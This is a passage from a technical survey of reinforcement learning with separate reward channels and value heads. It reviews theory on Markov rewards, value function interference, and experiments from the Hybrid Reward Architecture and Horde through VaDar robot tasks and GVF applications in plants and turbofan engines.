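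The usual solution is an augmented state, which combines the ordinary state with the totals collected so far. With discounting, it may also need the time step, because that determines how heavily later rewards will count. The number of augmented states grows quickly. A robot with 100 ordinary states and two whole-number totals that each range from 0 to 9 would need a table covering 10,000 augmented states.

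Silver and colleagues define an agent as a function of its whole history, so their framework allows for such memory. A scalar reward can therefore express more than the weighted-sum example suggests. But the designer still has to measure food and charge separately and choose a rule for turning them into one number.

### Which preferences fit a Markov reward

Standard algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference can be represented by the expected total of such a reward exactly when it satisfies five axioms. They let the discount vary between transitions, as White does for predictions. The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic conditions for maximising the expected value of some score, and the fifth concerns time. The table gives a way to break each axiom, using two more rules. Majority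 voting is the circular example from the discussion of Arrow's theorem. The lexicographic rule compares options on the most important channel and uses the next channel only to break ties.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are ranked or equally good | Treating justice and mercy as incomparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Majority voting among modules |
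| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option leaves their ranking unchanged | Maximin on averages |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | Lexicographic rule on averages |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the gap between them by that step's discount | Maximin on each trip's totals |

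Maximin on averages breaks independence. It prefers (4,4) to (1,9), but mixing each of them half and half with (9,1) gives averages of (6.5,2.5) and (5,5), which reverses the ranking. Maximin on each trip breaks only the axiom about time. On their own, the futures (4,0) and (0,4) both score 0. If the robot has already received (4,0), the first future leads to a score of 0 and the second to a score of 4, and no discount turns a gap of zero into a gap of 4. This rule satisfies the first four axioms, so a single reward with memory can represent it, but no single reward can represent the other four preferences in the table, even with memory.

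If the lexicographic rule ranks damage first and food second, any chance of falling into the ditch, however small, makes a trip worse than staying at home. A trip that yields food with no chance of a fall is better than staying at home, and no level of risk makes the two options equal. A weighted sum with a weight of 1,000 on damage gives similar results, but if a fall loses 20 points before weighting and a meal earns 10, the robot will still accept a one-in-a-million risk of a fall for a meal, as many designers would want.

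Whether these results refute the reward hypothesis depends on whether we accept the axioms as conditions that any sensible goal must meet. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must reject goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable. For engineers, the axioms are more useful for checking which rules they can give a standard algorithm.

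Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, fix the environment and the discount and consider rules that rank policies by their expected totals on each channel. They prove that a Markov reward can reproduce such a rule's full ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the channels can too. No Markov reward can reproduce the rankings given by maximin or the lexicographic rule, except in trivial cases, such as when one channel's total is the smallest under every policy. The same is true of maximising one channel while keeping another above a limit, unless the limit makes no difference or the two channels rank all policies alike.

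This result assumes that the reward must rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. If only the best policy matters, and it takes one fixed action in each state, a designer can give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other, but this requires already knowing the best action in each state. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones they find.

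Skalse and Abate's second result qualifies the claim by Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward can represent attitudes to risk. A cautious person might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The standard model of this preference applies a concave function to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount of at least 0.5, no Markov reward produces such a transformed total for every conceivable sequence of steps. A Markov reward can do so in a particular environment where each state reveals how the agent got there, and an augmented state supplies that kind of information.

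Even an agent that maximizes a weighted sum can reverse its preferences when the rewards have different discounts, as the robot did at the fork between food and the charger, and it can do so every day. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between play, with a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, and work, with a reward of 0.3 and a discount of 0.9. Always playing has a total value of 1.00, always working has 3.00, and playing today and working ever after has 3.20. The agent therefore plays today, faces the same choice tomorrow, and ends up always playing, which has the lowest value of the three plans.

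Pitis proves that this is a general conflict between reasonable assumptions. If the channels and the combined preference all satisfy the first four axioms, and the combined preference is indifferent whenever every channel is, then the combined value must be a weighted sum of the channel values. If today's ranking of tomorrow's options also always matches tomorrow's ranking, then every channel with nonzero weight must have the same discount. A designer who wants different discounts must therefore drop one of these assumptions. Pitis allows different discounts by letting the reward depend on the past, which requires one extra parameter per channel.

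Some limits of Markov rewards have little to do with the number of channels. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also found tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one of its counterexamples, which Bowling and colleagues analyse, an agent passes through two states and must go left in one and right in the other, but can do so in either order. If a reward makes both permitted policies optimal, each action is optimal in each state, so the forbidden policy of always going left is optimal too. Skalse and Abate give another example, the instruction to always remain *able* to return to the start. A reward for what actually happens cannot capture this in every environment, and it is not obvious that more rewards of the same kind would help.

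### Value function interference

Suppose the designer wants maximin on each trip and gives the robot separate value heads for food and charge. For the coin toss, both heads correctly predict 5. The robot therefore chooses the coin toss over (4,4), although every such trip will leave one channel at 1. Value heads predict averages, so any rule applied to their outputs evaluates average rewards rather than the rewards from each trip. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues call this failure "value function interference". Augmenting the state with past rewards doesn't prevent it, because the heads still average over future rewards.

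Their own demonstration uses three channels and scores each outcome as twice the first minus the product of the other two. One action yields (7,−1,−5) or (7,−5,−1) with equal probability, and both score $14 - 5 = 9$. The average, (7,−3,−3), scores only $14 - 9 = 5$. A second action always yields (8,−3,−3), which scores 7. An agent that scores the average outcome therefore picks the second action and gets 2 points less each time. They trained a Q-learning agent with vector values 100 times at each of many settings. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one of the runs ended with the wrong action.

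Interference can also occur when the environment has no randomness. In a second task, the agent moves to a state where it can choose either of the two outcomes worth 9. If it breaks the tie at random, its own choices make the outcome random, and the heads in the previous state again learn the misleading average. A fixed rule for breaking ties prevented the wrong final choice in almost 30% of all runs, but some settings still failed every time, probably because the preferred action keeps changing while the estimates settle. When the experimenters lowered one reward by 0.0001, which made one of the tied actions slightly better, almost all runs found the best policy. The experiments used lookup tables on tiny problems. Vamplew and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with neural networks, whose preferred actions change very often, but did not test this.

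They suggest two remedies for a rule about individual outcomes. The agent could learn the whole distribution of future reward vectors and apply the rule to each possible outcome before averaging. Alternatively, it could learn from a single reward equal to the change in the score, as in the scalar reply above. The second remedy is simpler and eliminates interference, but it removes much of the reason for having separate heads, because the agent no longer learns the separate values that might explain its choices and can't learn policies for several trade-offs at once.

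### Sensitivity to overestimation

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it bootstraps from the action with the highest estimate, which is often too high by chance. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the actions correctly, but a rule with a threshold may not. For instance, if the robot rejects any route with a predicted damage value below −2.5, and its damage head overestimates by 1, it will fail to reject a route whose true value is −3.

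Vamplew and colleagues measured this effect on the submarine benchmark. They added errors to the true values of the ten policies and counted wrong choices over 1,000 trials with randomly drawn weights or thresholds. Adding the same error to every policy never changed the choice under a weighted sum. Under a rule that maximises treasure subject to a time limit, even small errors of this kind caused many wrong choices, and large ones made almost every choice wrong. With a limit of 13 time steps, adding 2.5 to every value moved a policy that takes 14 steps from eighth place to first. A rule that minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal point fell in between. When the errors differed between policies, as they would in practice, the weighted sum also led to mistakes, though fewer than the time-limit rule. Because the errors were artificial, the experiment shows how sensitive each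 rule is but not how large a trained agent's errors would be. Still, the results suggest that a hard limit on one channel may not make a robot safer if the head that predicts that channel is inaccurate.

### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent no longer needs its reward once it has stopped learning, because its policy depends only on the state. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state still needs it, because it uses its total rewards so far to choose its next action. Providing the rewards is easy in a video game, where the score is always available, but harder for a robot whose trainers measured them with thermal cameras, motion capture or accelerometers that its users will not have. In some tasks, such as those where the only reward comes at the end, the agent can act without them.

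They propose training a reward model to predict the missing rewards from what the robot can observe. But the agent has to use the model during training. In their example, the random first step has an average reward of (2,2), so the model predicts (2,2) whether the agent received (4,0) or (0,4). An agent trained with the true rewards has never encountered totals of (2,2), and those totals don't show which reward to choose next, so its average score falls from 4 to 2. The task also offers another route that always yields (3,3). An agent trained with the model's predictions can learn to take this route and score 3.

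If an agent relies on reward after deployment, faulty sensors also keep affecting its behavior after it stops learning. For example, if pebbles trigger the food sensor, a robot that uses maximin will record food it doesn't have and go to charge its battery.

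## Controlled comparisons in games and simulated worlds

In theory, shared-policy heads can improve an agent only by helping it learn, while separate-policy heads have simpler targets but can leave the agent waiting forever. Experimenters can measure these effects well in simulated worlds by training two agents that differ only in whether they add their rewards before or after learning. However, many of the best-known comparisons also changed several other things.

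### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues note that two very different sets of values can lead to the same choices, and one set may be much easier to learn. The designer of their agent, HRA, splits the reward into channels that add up to the original. Ideally each channel depends on only a few features of the state, which in a game usually means one channel per object. The network has one head per channel, and the agent sums the heads' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

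The heads can learn from either of two targets:

$$y^i = r^i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^i(s',a') \qquad \text{or} \qquad y^i = r^i + \frac{\gamma}{|A|} \sum_{a'} Q^i(s',a')$$

With the first target, each head learns the value of its own separate policy. The second target averages over all $|A|$ next actions, so every head evaluates the random policy, and the sum of the heads is exactly that policy's value. The agent itself doesn't act at random, but van Seijen and colleagues found that choosing the action with the highest total still works well in many navigation tasks. A random walker tends to reach nearby fruit sooner than distant fruit, so actions that bring the agent closer to fruit tend to have higher values.

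"Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning" compared its agent, HRA, with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, on a 10 × 10 grid. Each episode placed fruit at five of ten possible locations, and the agent received +1 for each piece it ate. Both agents had the same network, with a hidden layer of 250 units, ten heads (one per location) and a final layer that added up the heads. DQN computed its error on the total, while HRA computed a separate error on each head. Both learned from the steps of an agent moving at random, so neither could gain by exploring better.

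HRA clearly outperformed DQN. It did best with the random-policy target, whereas DQN did best with its usual target, the value of the optimal policy. The choice of target alone doesn't explain HRA's advantage, because switching DQN to the random-policy target made it worse. With that target, both agents were trying to learn the same kind of total with the same network. Apart from a learning rate and discount that the experimenters tuned for each method, the only difference was that HRA computed a separate error for each part of the reward. This is good evidence that splitting the reward can speed up learning, at least on a small problem.

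Van Seijen and colleagues then gave HRA more information about the task in three steps, each of which improved its performance a lot. First, they restricted each head's input to the agent's position and that head's own fruit. Second, they identified for each head the states that offered no further reward, which simplified the problem so much that a lookup table could replace the hidden layer. Third, they replaced the fruit values with GVFs for reaching each location, which can learn even when the location has no fruit. But when DQN used the restricted network from the first step, its performance fell, probably because the optimal values depend on where all the fruit is. Much of HRA's advantage therefore comes from simpler targets that let a designer build in knowledge of the task.

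### What produced the Ms. Pac-Man scores

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. The experimenters' software extracted the position of every object from the screen and gave these positions to HRA as input. As the agent moved around the maze, it created a GVF for each location it reached, predicting how soon an agent moving at random would get there. The head for a pellet multiplies the GVF for the pellet's location by 10, the number of points for eating it. The head for a ghost multiplies the GVF for the ghost's current location by −1,000. The agent learned about 1,800 GVFs. Each one covers only around a thousand states, compared with about $10^{77}$ possible arrangements of the screen, so a lookup table can represent it.

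The table compares HRA with human players, the best earlier programs and A3C, an actor-critic algorithm with a single summed reward. Researchers use two tests for Atari games. The fixed-start test has a random delay meant to vary the start, but in Ms. Pac-Man the delay ends during the inactive opening, so every game starts the same way. The random-start test begins from different points in games played by people.

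| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

The two A3C rows show that extracting the objects by hand doesn't explain HRA's score. A3C did about equally badly with and without the extracted objects, even though it trained on 800 million frames and HRA on about 150 million. But HRA had other advantages. The experimenters added the −1,000 reward for touching a ghost, which isn't part of the game's own scoring, and they don't describe giving it to A3C. HRA also had separate lookup tables for each maze, weights that the experimenters chose by hand, and heads for exploration. A fair test of splitting the reward would give all of these to an agent with one summed reward. Without such a test, the fruit experiment is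 better evidence for separate heads than the more famous Ms. Pac-Man score.

The appendix describes a problem with the weights during development. An early version reached about 10,000 points and then got worse as it continued to learn. Van Seijen and colleagues examined its games and found that it had trouble finishing levels. While the maze was full, the combined pellet values could compete with the ghost values, but when only a few pellets remained, the agent kept avoiding ghosts instead of eating the pellets. The random-policy target may have contributed, because it values states as if the agent moved randomly and couldn't dodge ghosts.

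The engineers fixed this by rescaling the combined values of everything that earns points to between 0 and 1, and changing the ghost weight to −10. With one pellet left, the ghost weight had been 100 times the pellet weight. After the change, it was 10 times the highest possible score for points, however few pellets remained. As with the state-by-state normalisation discussed earlier, the agent no longer maximises a fixed sum of rewards, because the last pellet counts for as much as a whole maze of them. Separate channels made the fault easy to fix, but the engineers had to watch the agent play to find it.

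Van Seijen and colleagues also report a score of 999,990, the highest the game can display before the counter returns to zero. To reach it, they added a head that stored any sequence of actions that had completed a level without losing a life. When the agent reached the same level again, this head gave the recorded action a value high enough to outweigh all the other heads. The method works only because the fixed-start game unfolds identically each time, a weakness in the test that the experimenters deliberately exploited.

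### Other games and learned splits

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) later compared their agent, MD3QN, with HRA on six Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man, using ordinary pixel input. They split each game's reward by type, such as 10 points for a pellet and 200 or more for a ghost. MD3QN predicts the joint distribution of all the channels' future totals, so it can represent, for example, that two rewards never occur together. It matched or beat HRA on all six games. Its heads bootstrap from the action with the highest summed value, whereas each HRA head uses its own best action, so the advantage could come from the distributions, the shared policy or both.

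The comparison with a third agent, MMDQN, is more informative about separation because MMDQN uses the same distributional method but learns only from the summed reward. MD3QN failed to beat it on several games. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relationship between the channels doesn't matter much for playing Atari well. Each agent had only three training runs per game, so the comparison might have missed small differences. Still, the large advantage in the Ms. Pac-Man table doesn't reappear when the single-reward agent uses an equally strong method.

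All these experiments relied on a person to split the reward. Splitting it automatically is difficult because any reward has endless possible splits, and most are useless. For example, an agent could give each of four channels a quarter of every reward, but the four heads would then learn the same thing. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, train a network to find channels that an agent can pursue one at a time. If $U_i^{j}$ is the value on channel $i$ of the policy that is best for channel $j$, they maximise

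$$\sum_i U_i^{i} - \sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{j}$$

The first sum favours channels with plenty of reward to collect, and the second penalises collecting one channel's reward while pursuing another's. In a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner, a network with four channels learned to assign one corner to each. With two channels, it assigned each the corners in one half of the grid.

Training sometimes failed. A channel could stay empty if its reward fell to zero before its policy had learned to collect any, and one run put all four corners on a single channel. Grimm and Singh reduced the problem by giving extra weight to whichever channel was closest to becoming empty. They also learned four splits for each experiment and kept the one with the best score. Engineers who hope to infer an agent's drives from learned channels should therefore expect the channels to vary between runs and with how many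 channels there are.

### Agents with several needs

An animal must keep its food, water and temperature within limits, and satisfying one need often means neglecting another. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built a small grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. The agent had four internal levels, each of which fell slowly over time and rose when the agent visited the matching resource. Every level started at 0.5 and had a target of 5, and the agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

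One agent was a DQN whose reward combined all four needs. The other, modular agent had a separate DQN for each need and chose the action with the highest summed value. Each module used Q-learning on its own reward, so these were separate-policy heads. Every network received the same inputs, including all four internal levels, and the two agents had the same total number of parameters, about 1.09 million. Both used a discount factor of 0.5, which worked best for the single DQN. This low discount also makes the modular agent less likely to get stuck waiting.

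Dulberg and colleagues varied how long each agent spent gradually reducing its random exploration, from a single step to 10,000 steps. The single DQN needed a long exploration period to do well. With almost no random exploration, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single DQN. The researchers suggest that the modules help one another explore, because when the water module takes the agent to a new corner, the food module learns about that corner too. However, multiple heads don't always have this effect. HRA performed very poorly in Ms. Pac-Man without its exploration heads because it kept repeating the same bad route. The results probably differ because the needs in the grid world keep changing, so control passes from module to module, whereas a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is always worth 10 points.

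Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the networks had encountered. The modular agent continued to satisfy its other three needs, while the single DQN's performance on them deteriorated and didn't clearly recover. This could mean that separate drives protect an agent from a fault in one of them. But the two agents' rewards also differed. For both, the reward on each step was the reduction in a measure of unmet need. If $d_i$ is the distance of need $i$ from its target, the single DQN's measure was

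$$D = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4}$$

while each module's measure was just $d_i^2$. These don't add up to the same thing. Suppose one need is 3 below its target and the others are satisfied. Reducing the gap to 2 lowers $D$ from 9 to 4, so either design gives a reward of 5. Once another level is stuck at 20, its distance of 15 contributes 50,625 under the square root, and the same improvement earns the single DQN only about 0.14. The module for that need still receives 5. If the code follows the published formula, the fault therefore removed nearly all of the single DQN's incentive to look after its other needs. A DQN trained on the plain sum of the four module rewards would show whether the separate networks provide any protection of their own.

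Dulberg and colleagues extended these simulations to more environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Modular agents again explored without external prompting and coped better with changing environments, and they still satisfied their needs well as the number of needs grew. The supporting analysis suggests that the last two advantages came from better exploration and more efficient representations. The combined formula from 2022 could also make the modular agents' advantage grow with the number of needs, because each additional unmet need makes $D$ less sensitive to the others. With all four needs 3 below target, reducing one gap to 2 earns the single DQN only 1.9. Tests of larger numbers of needs should therefore also include an agent that learns from the plain sum.

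### Heads for novelty bonuses

Some agents receive a second reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helps in games where points are rare. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues used separate value heads for points and novelty. Their agent's novelty reward is its error in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. This error tends to be large for unfamiliar screens. They needed two heads because they wanted the total for points to stop when the game ended but the total for novelty to continue into the next game. If the novelty total also stopped, the agent would avoid risky new places, because losing the game would cut off all future novelty reward.

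Tests on the game Montezuma's Revenge examined these two changes separately. The agent explored more rooms when the novelty total continued across games. When both totals stopped at the end of the game, two heads were not measurably better than one. The benefit of two heads came from allowing each total its own stopping rule.

Agent57, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses two separate networks, one for points and one for novelty. It learns a family of policies that give different weights to novelty. Both networks evaluate the same policy, so their weighted sum is a valid estimate of that policy's value. In one test, a room contained a coin that ended the episode when the agent picked it up. A policy weighted towards points should go straight to the coin, while one weighted towards novelty should avoid it and keep exploring. An earlier agent with a single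 network had difficulty learning both behaviours, and splitting the network helped. Agent57 was the first program to exceed a standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, but it also had a new mechanism for choosing among its policies, so its overall score doesn't measure the effect of the split alone.

### Robot tasks in 2026

The most recent comparison involves much harder problems, such as loading a dishwasher with a simulated robot arm. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into three to seven subgoals. To soak a pan, for instance, the robot must lift the pan, put it in the sink, lift a sponge, put it in the pan and turn on the tap. The method, VaDar, gives each subgoal its own reward channel, which yields −1 per step until the robot completes the subgoal and +5 per step afterwards. The critic learns a value for every subgoal at every step, and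 a single policy trains on a weighted sum of these values. By default, the sum leaves out the current subgoal and includes the later unfinished ones, which encourages the robot to grasp the pan in a way that helps with the next step. VaDar also caps the value targets, because with a discount of 0.99 the value of a finished subgoal would otherwise climb towards $5/(1-0.99) = 500$.

All the agents first learned from demonstrations and then practised on their own. On the dishwasher task, VaDar was the only method that learned to succeed reliably, and on the pan task it succeeded nearly twice as often as the next best method. Some competing methods received the same subgoal information, including one that gives the policy its next subgoal. On easier tasks, these methods often did about as well as VaDar.

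The most important baseline adds the subgoal rewards together before learning and trains a single-valued critic on the total. It failed to learn the harder kitchen tasks and learned more slowly elsewhere. Saxena and colleagues prove that the two designs would assign the same value to every action if the weights were fixed and the estimates perfect. Their full method also changes the weights as the robot completes subgoals and caps the targets, so the two agents' goals weren't identical. Still, the size of the performance gap suggests that learning the values separately helps a great deal when success requires a long series of steps.

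Another experiment suggests why. Saxena and colleagues trained all the subgoal values as usual but let only the value of the final goal influence the policy. On several tasks, the robot did nearly as well as with the full method. The intermediate values in this experiment act as extra training for the critic, so in the terms used earlier they are predictions rather than drives. The faster learning that HRA showed in the fruit test therefore persists on modern tasks. But VaDar achieves it without HRA's separate-policy targets, since all of its values concern the one policy that the robot follows. Because every agent started from demonstrations, these experiments can't show whether separate drives also improve exploration.

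To test the critic alone, Saxena and colleagues froze a policy that had learned only from demonstrations. The policy proposed several short sequences of actions, and the critic chose among them. With four proposals, VaDar's critic raised success at arranging a tea set from 23% to 55%, and at hanging a tool from 32% to 77%. A critic that learned only from the final reward reached 23% on the tea task and 44% on the tool task, though it also had less information. With 64 proposals, success on the tea task fell to 22% with VaDar's critic and 2% with the other. A larger set contains more unusual actions, and the critic picks those it overrates. Separate values don't prevent this error, which resembles reward hacking because optimising an imperfect score harder leads to a worse outcome.

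VaDar can also keep a task reward separate from a safety penalty. In one simulation, a robot had to push a T-shaped block into place without touching an obstacle. VaDar used separate value heads for progress and safety, while a comparison agent used a single critic for their weighted sum. With a safety weight of 0.1 or 1, the two agents performed about equally well. At 5 or more, the single-critic agent almost never succeeded, while VaDar's performance fell only moderately at 5 and it still made some progress at 10. Saxena and colleagues suggest that separate heads are easier to train because changing the weight doesn't change what each head has to learn. However, they capped the task values in VaDar but not in the single critic, which changes the balance between task and safety. The experiment therefore can't show how much of VaDar's tolerance for large safety weights comes from separating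 the two values.

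## Large collections of predictions: robots, plants and auxiliary tasks

Some systems go much further than VaDar and learn hundreds or thousands of extra predictions, mostly about sensor readings rather than rewards. A laptop can learn this many in real time. But a prediction affects a robot's behaviour only if someone connects the two, and in many of these systems no one does.

### Horde

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent made of many independent learners, called demons. Each demon learns one GVF, with its own cumulant, policy and time scale. All the demons learn from the same stream of experience, so the robot can learn about hundreds of things at once from an hour of driving.

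A prediction demon evaluates a fixed policy. A control demon evaluates the policy that always takes the action with the highest value in its own estimates, so it learns to maximise its cumulant. Demons can also use each other's predictions. For example, one demon could learn the probability of a bump within a few seconds of random movement, which is in effect a measure of being near an obstacle. Another could then predict whether following a wall to its end would leave the robot near an obstacle.

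The first trials used the Critterbot, a wheeled robot sturdy enough to drive into walls for hours. One demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to reach an obstacle if it kept driving forward. Another predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop. The experimenters started the robot on carpet, then suspended it in the air, then put it on a wooden floor, and this second prediction adjusted after each change.

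Eight control demons then learned from the same random spinning, each with a different sensor reading as its cumulant. After 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours, all eight had learned near-optimal policies. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps to become similarly competent, so learning all eight in parallel took half as long as learning them one after another would have. The demons' policies controlled the robot only when the experimenters paused the learning to give one demon a 250-step test. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that they only suggested how an agent could use what its demons learn.

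### Learning about policies the robot isn't following

Most of Horde's demons learn off-policy, so their estimates could diverge under ordinary temporal-difference learning. Horde therefore uses a gradient temporal-difference method, which adds a correction to each update. White, Modayil and Sutton (2018) used a closely related method, GTD(λ), on the same kind of robot in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, which first appeared in 2012.

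Their software turned the readings of 53 sensors into a vector $\phi$ of 6,065 features, of which exactly 457 were 1 at any moment and the rest 0. Each learner has a weight vector $\theta$ and predicts $\theta \cdot \phi$, which is just the sum of 457 weights. At every step, it compares the probability of the robot's action under the policy it is learning about, $\pi$, with the probability under the policy the robot is following, $b$:

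$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}$$

The robot had five actions. Half the time it repeated its last action, and otherwise it picked one at random. If it was already driving forward, it therefore continued with probability 0.6, and if it was doing something else, it switched to driving forward with probability 0.1. For a learner whose policy is always to drive forward, $\rho$ is about 1.7 in the first case and 10 in the second. If the robot does anything else, $\rho$ is 0 and the prediction weights stay the same. Each learner can thus use snippets of relevant behaviour, although the occasional large ratio makes its updates noisy.

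In the simplest version of GTD, which omits the memory of earlier steps, the updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\rho\left[\delta\,\phi - \gamma(\phi \cdot w)\,\phi'\right], \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\left[\rho\delta - \phi \cdot w\right]\phi$$

where $\phi'$ is the next feature vector and $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error. Without the term containing $w$, this is ordinary temporal-difference learning. That method raises the current prediction towards its target but ignores the fact that the same weights also determine the target, which may rise too. The second weight vector, $w$, learns to estimate the average error from the current features. If that estimate is positive, the correction lowers the weights on the next state's features, which holds the target down.

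These updates need only sums and products of vectors, so the work per step is proportional to the number of features. A least-squares method would maintain a matrix with $6{,}065^2$, or about 37 million, entries for each policy and time scale. With GTD, doubling the number of learners doubles the computation, and the computation per step doesn't grow as the robot gains experience. GTD has a convergence guarantee but still depends on suitable learning rates. White and colleagues saw predictions diverge in early runs with more aggressive settings.

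### How many predictions, and how accurate

In the largest of these trials, the robot made predictions about only one policy. It followed the wall of a two-metre pen and predicted all 53 sensor readings and 487 of its features at four time scales, from 0.1 to 8 seconds (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011, *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*). The term "nexting" comes from psychology, where it refers to the small predictions that people make continually, such as expecting the next note of a melody.

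| Trial | Predictions | Policies | Computation per 100 ms step | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexting | 2,160 | 1 | 55 ms | 3 h 20 min |
| Off-policy, with driving tests | 795 | 5 | 45 ms | 7.3 h |
| Off-policy, without driving tests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 85 ms | 7 h |

The first two trials ran on laptops and the third on a four-core desktop computer. Modayil and colleagues evaluated the nexting predictions for one light sensor by calculating the best possible weights from the complete log of the run. By the end, the weights the robot had learned online were almost as accurate, and most of the improvement had come in the first 30 minutes. Even the best weights left some error with the robot's features.

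Off-policy predictions are harder to check because the robot doesn't normally follow the policies they are about. In the 795-prediction trial, White and colleagues interrupted the robot about every five seconds, made it repeat one action for five seconds, and compared the results with its predictions. They divided each squared error by the variance of the outcome, so a learner that always predicts the average scores 1. By the end, the mean score was below 1. Beating the average is a modest standard, although the mean was raised by sensors that never changed, which automatically scored 1.

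These tests used half of the robot's data and would have been impractical for 1,000 policies. The longest predictions in that trial need over 30 seconds each to check, so testing 1,000 policies once at that length would take more than eight hours. White and colleagues instead measured how far the estimates were from satisfying the bootstrapping equation, ignoring any discrepancy that the features couldn't represent. The learner can estimate this quantity with little extra computation because $w$ already contains most of the calculation. In a separate run with 265 predictions, this quantity changed in roughly the same way as the error on driving tests.

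However, a learner whose only feature is a constant can reduce this measure to zero while predicting only an average. The 1,000-policy trial is therefore good evidence that the method is fast enough and that its estimates were settling, but weaker evidence that they were accurate.

### Predictions for people to read

The simplest use of a prediction is to show it to someone. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the Real World*, studied a Canadian drinking-water plant whose sensors produce 480 values every second. The data change when the filters run backwards for cleaning, operators clean a sensor, or melting snow muddies the river each spring. The plant had no accurate simulator, so they trained predictors on old logs and then kept training them on live data. These predictors did significantly better than ones that stopped learning after the logs. This result strongly supports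 using methods that need little enough computation to update at every step when a system changes with the seasons.

Janjua and colleagues also compared GVFs with the more familiar method of predicting a sensor's value a fixed number of steps ahead. The GVFs had lower normalised error with the same inputs and network size, but their target is a weighted total of many future readings, which is smoother than any single reading and probably easier to learn. An operator who needs to know about a brief surge at a particular time might still prefer the fixed-step forecast, despite its higher error.

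In *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) use GVFs to predict how long a machine will last and how it will fail. For remaining life, the cumulant is 1 for each operating step until the machine fails. Each type of failure has its own GVF, which works like the simulated taxi's collision prediction and, without discounting, gives the probability of that failure.

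This approach lets a learner use records that don't include a failure. If a fragment shows a machine moving from condition A to condition B in one step, and machines in condition B usually last another 40 steps, then a machine in condition A should last about 41. Yan and colleagues tested this on NASA's C-MAPSS benchmark of simulated turbofan engines. With complete records, the average error in predicted remaining life was 20–22% of an engine's lifespan for the GVFs and 22–29% for a supervised network of the same design. When both had only anonymous fragments from a tenth of the pool, the GVFs' error was 23–26%, while the supervised network's was 41–65% because it could use only the fragments that ended in failure. Yan and colleagues chose each method's settings partly by its performance on the test engines, so all these figures may be optimistic.

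Even an accurate GVF can mislead someone who doesn't know its definition. Yan and colleagues predicted remaining life with a discount of 0.995, then converted the result back into steps with a formula that is exact only when the time of failure is certain. If an engine is equally likely to fail after 50 steps or 150, its expected life is 100 steps, but the formula gives about 94.

### Predictions that trigger a response

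An engineer can also connect a prediction to a fixed response. For instance, Horde has demons that predict the time to reach an obstacle and the time to stop, and an engineer could program the robot to brake whenever the first fell close to the second. The robot learns when to brake, but the engineer chooses the response in advance.

The impact prediction should assume that the robot keeps driving forward. If it instead described the robot's actual behaviour, including braking, the learner would correctly predict that crashes were unlikely once braking had prevented a few. The robot would then stop braking and crash again. A prediction about driving forward avoids this problem because braking doesn't change what would happen if the robot kept going. This is a practical reason to learn about policies the robot isn't following.

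People with prosthetic arms often have only a few muscle signals to control several joints, so they must keep switching between the elbow, wrist and hand. Ann Edwards, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues reported in 2016 on a robotic arm that learned to predict which joint its user would want next, and used the prediction only to move that joint up the switching order. One amputee and several able-bodied participants needed fewer switches and spent less time switching than with a fixed order.

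Graves, Günther and Luo (2020), in *Affordance as general value function*, suggest a more flexible use. An affordance is something, helpful or harmful, that a situation allows an animal or robot to do. A self-driving car that needs to turn left across traffic could predict and compare the outcomes of turning now and of waiting a moment first. They cite several robots that already use GVFs for control, but observe that there was no general computational framework for using such predictions.

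### Predictions that train a network

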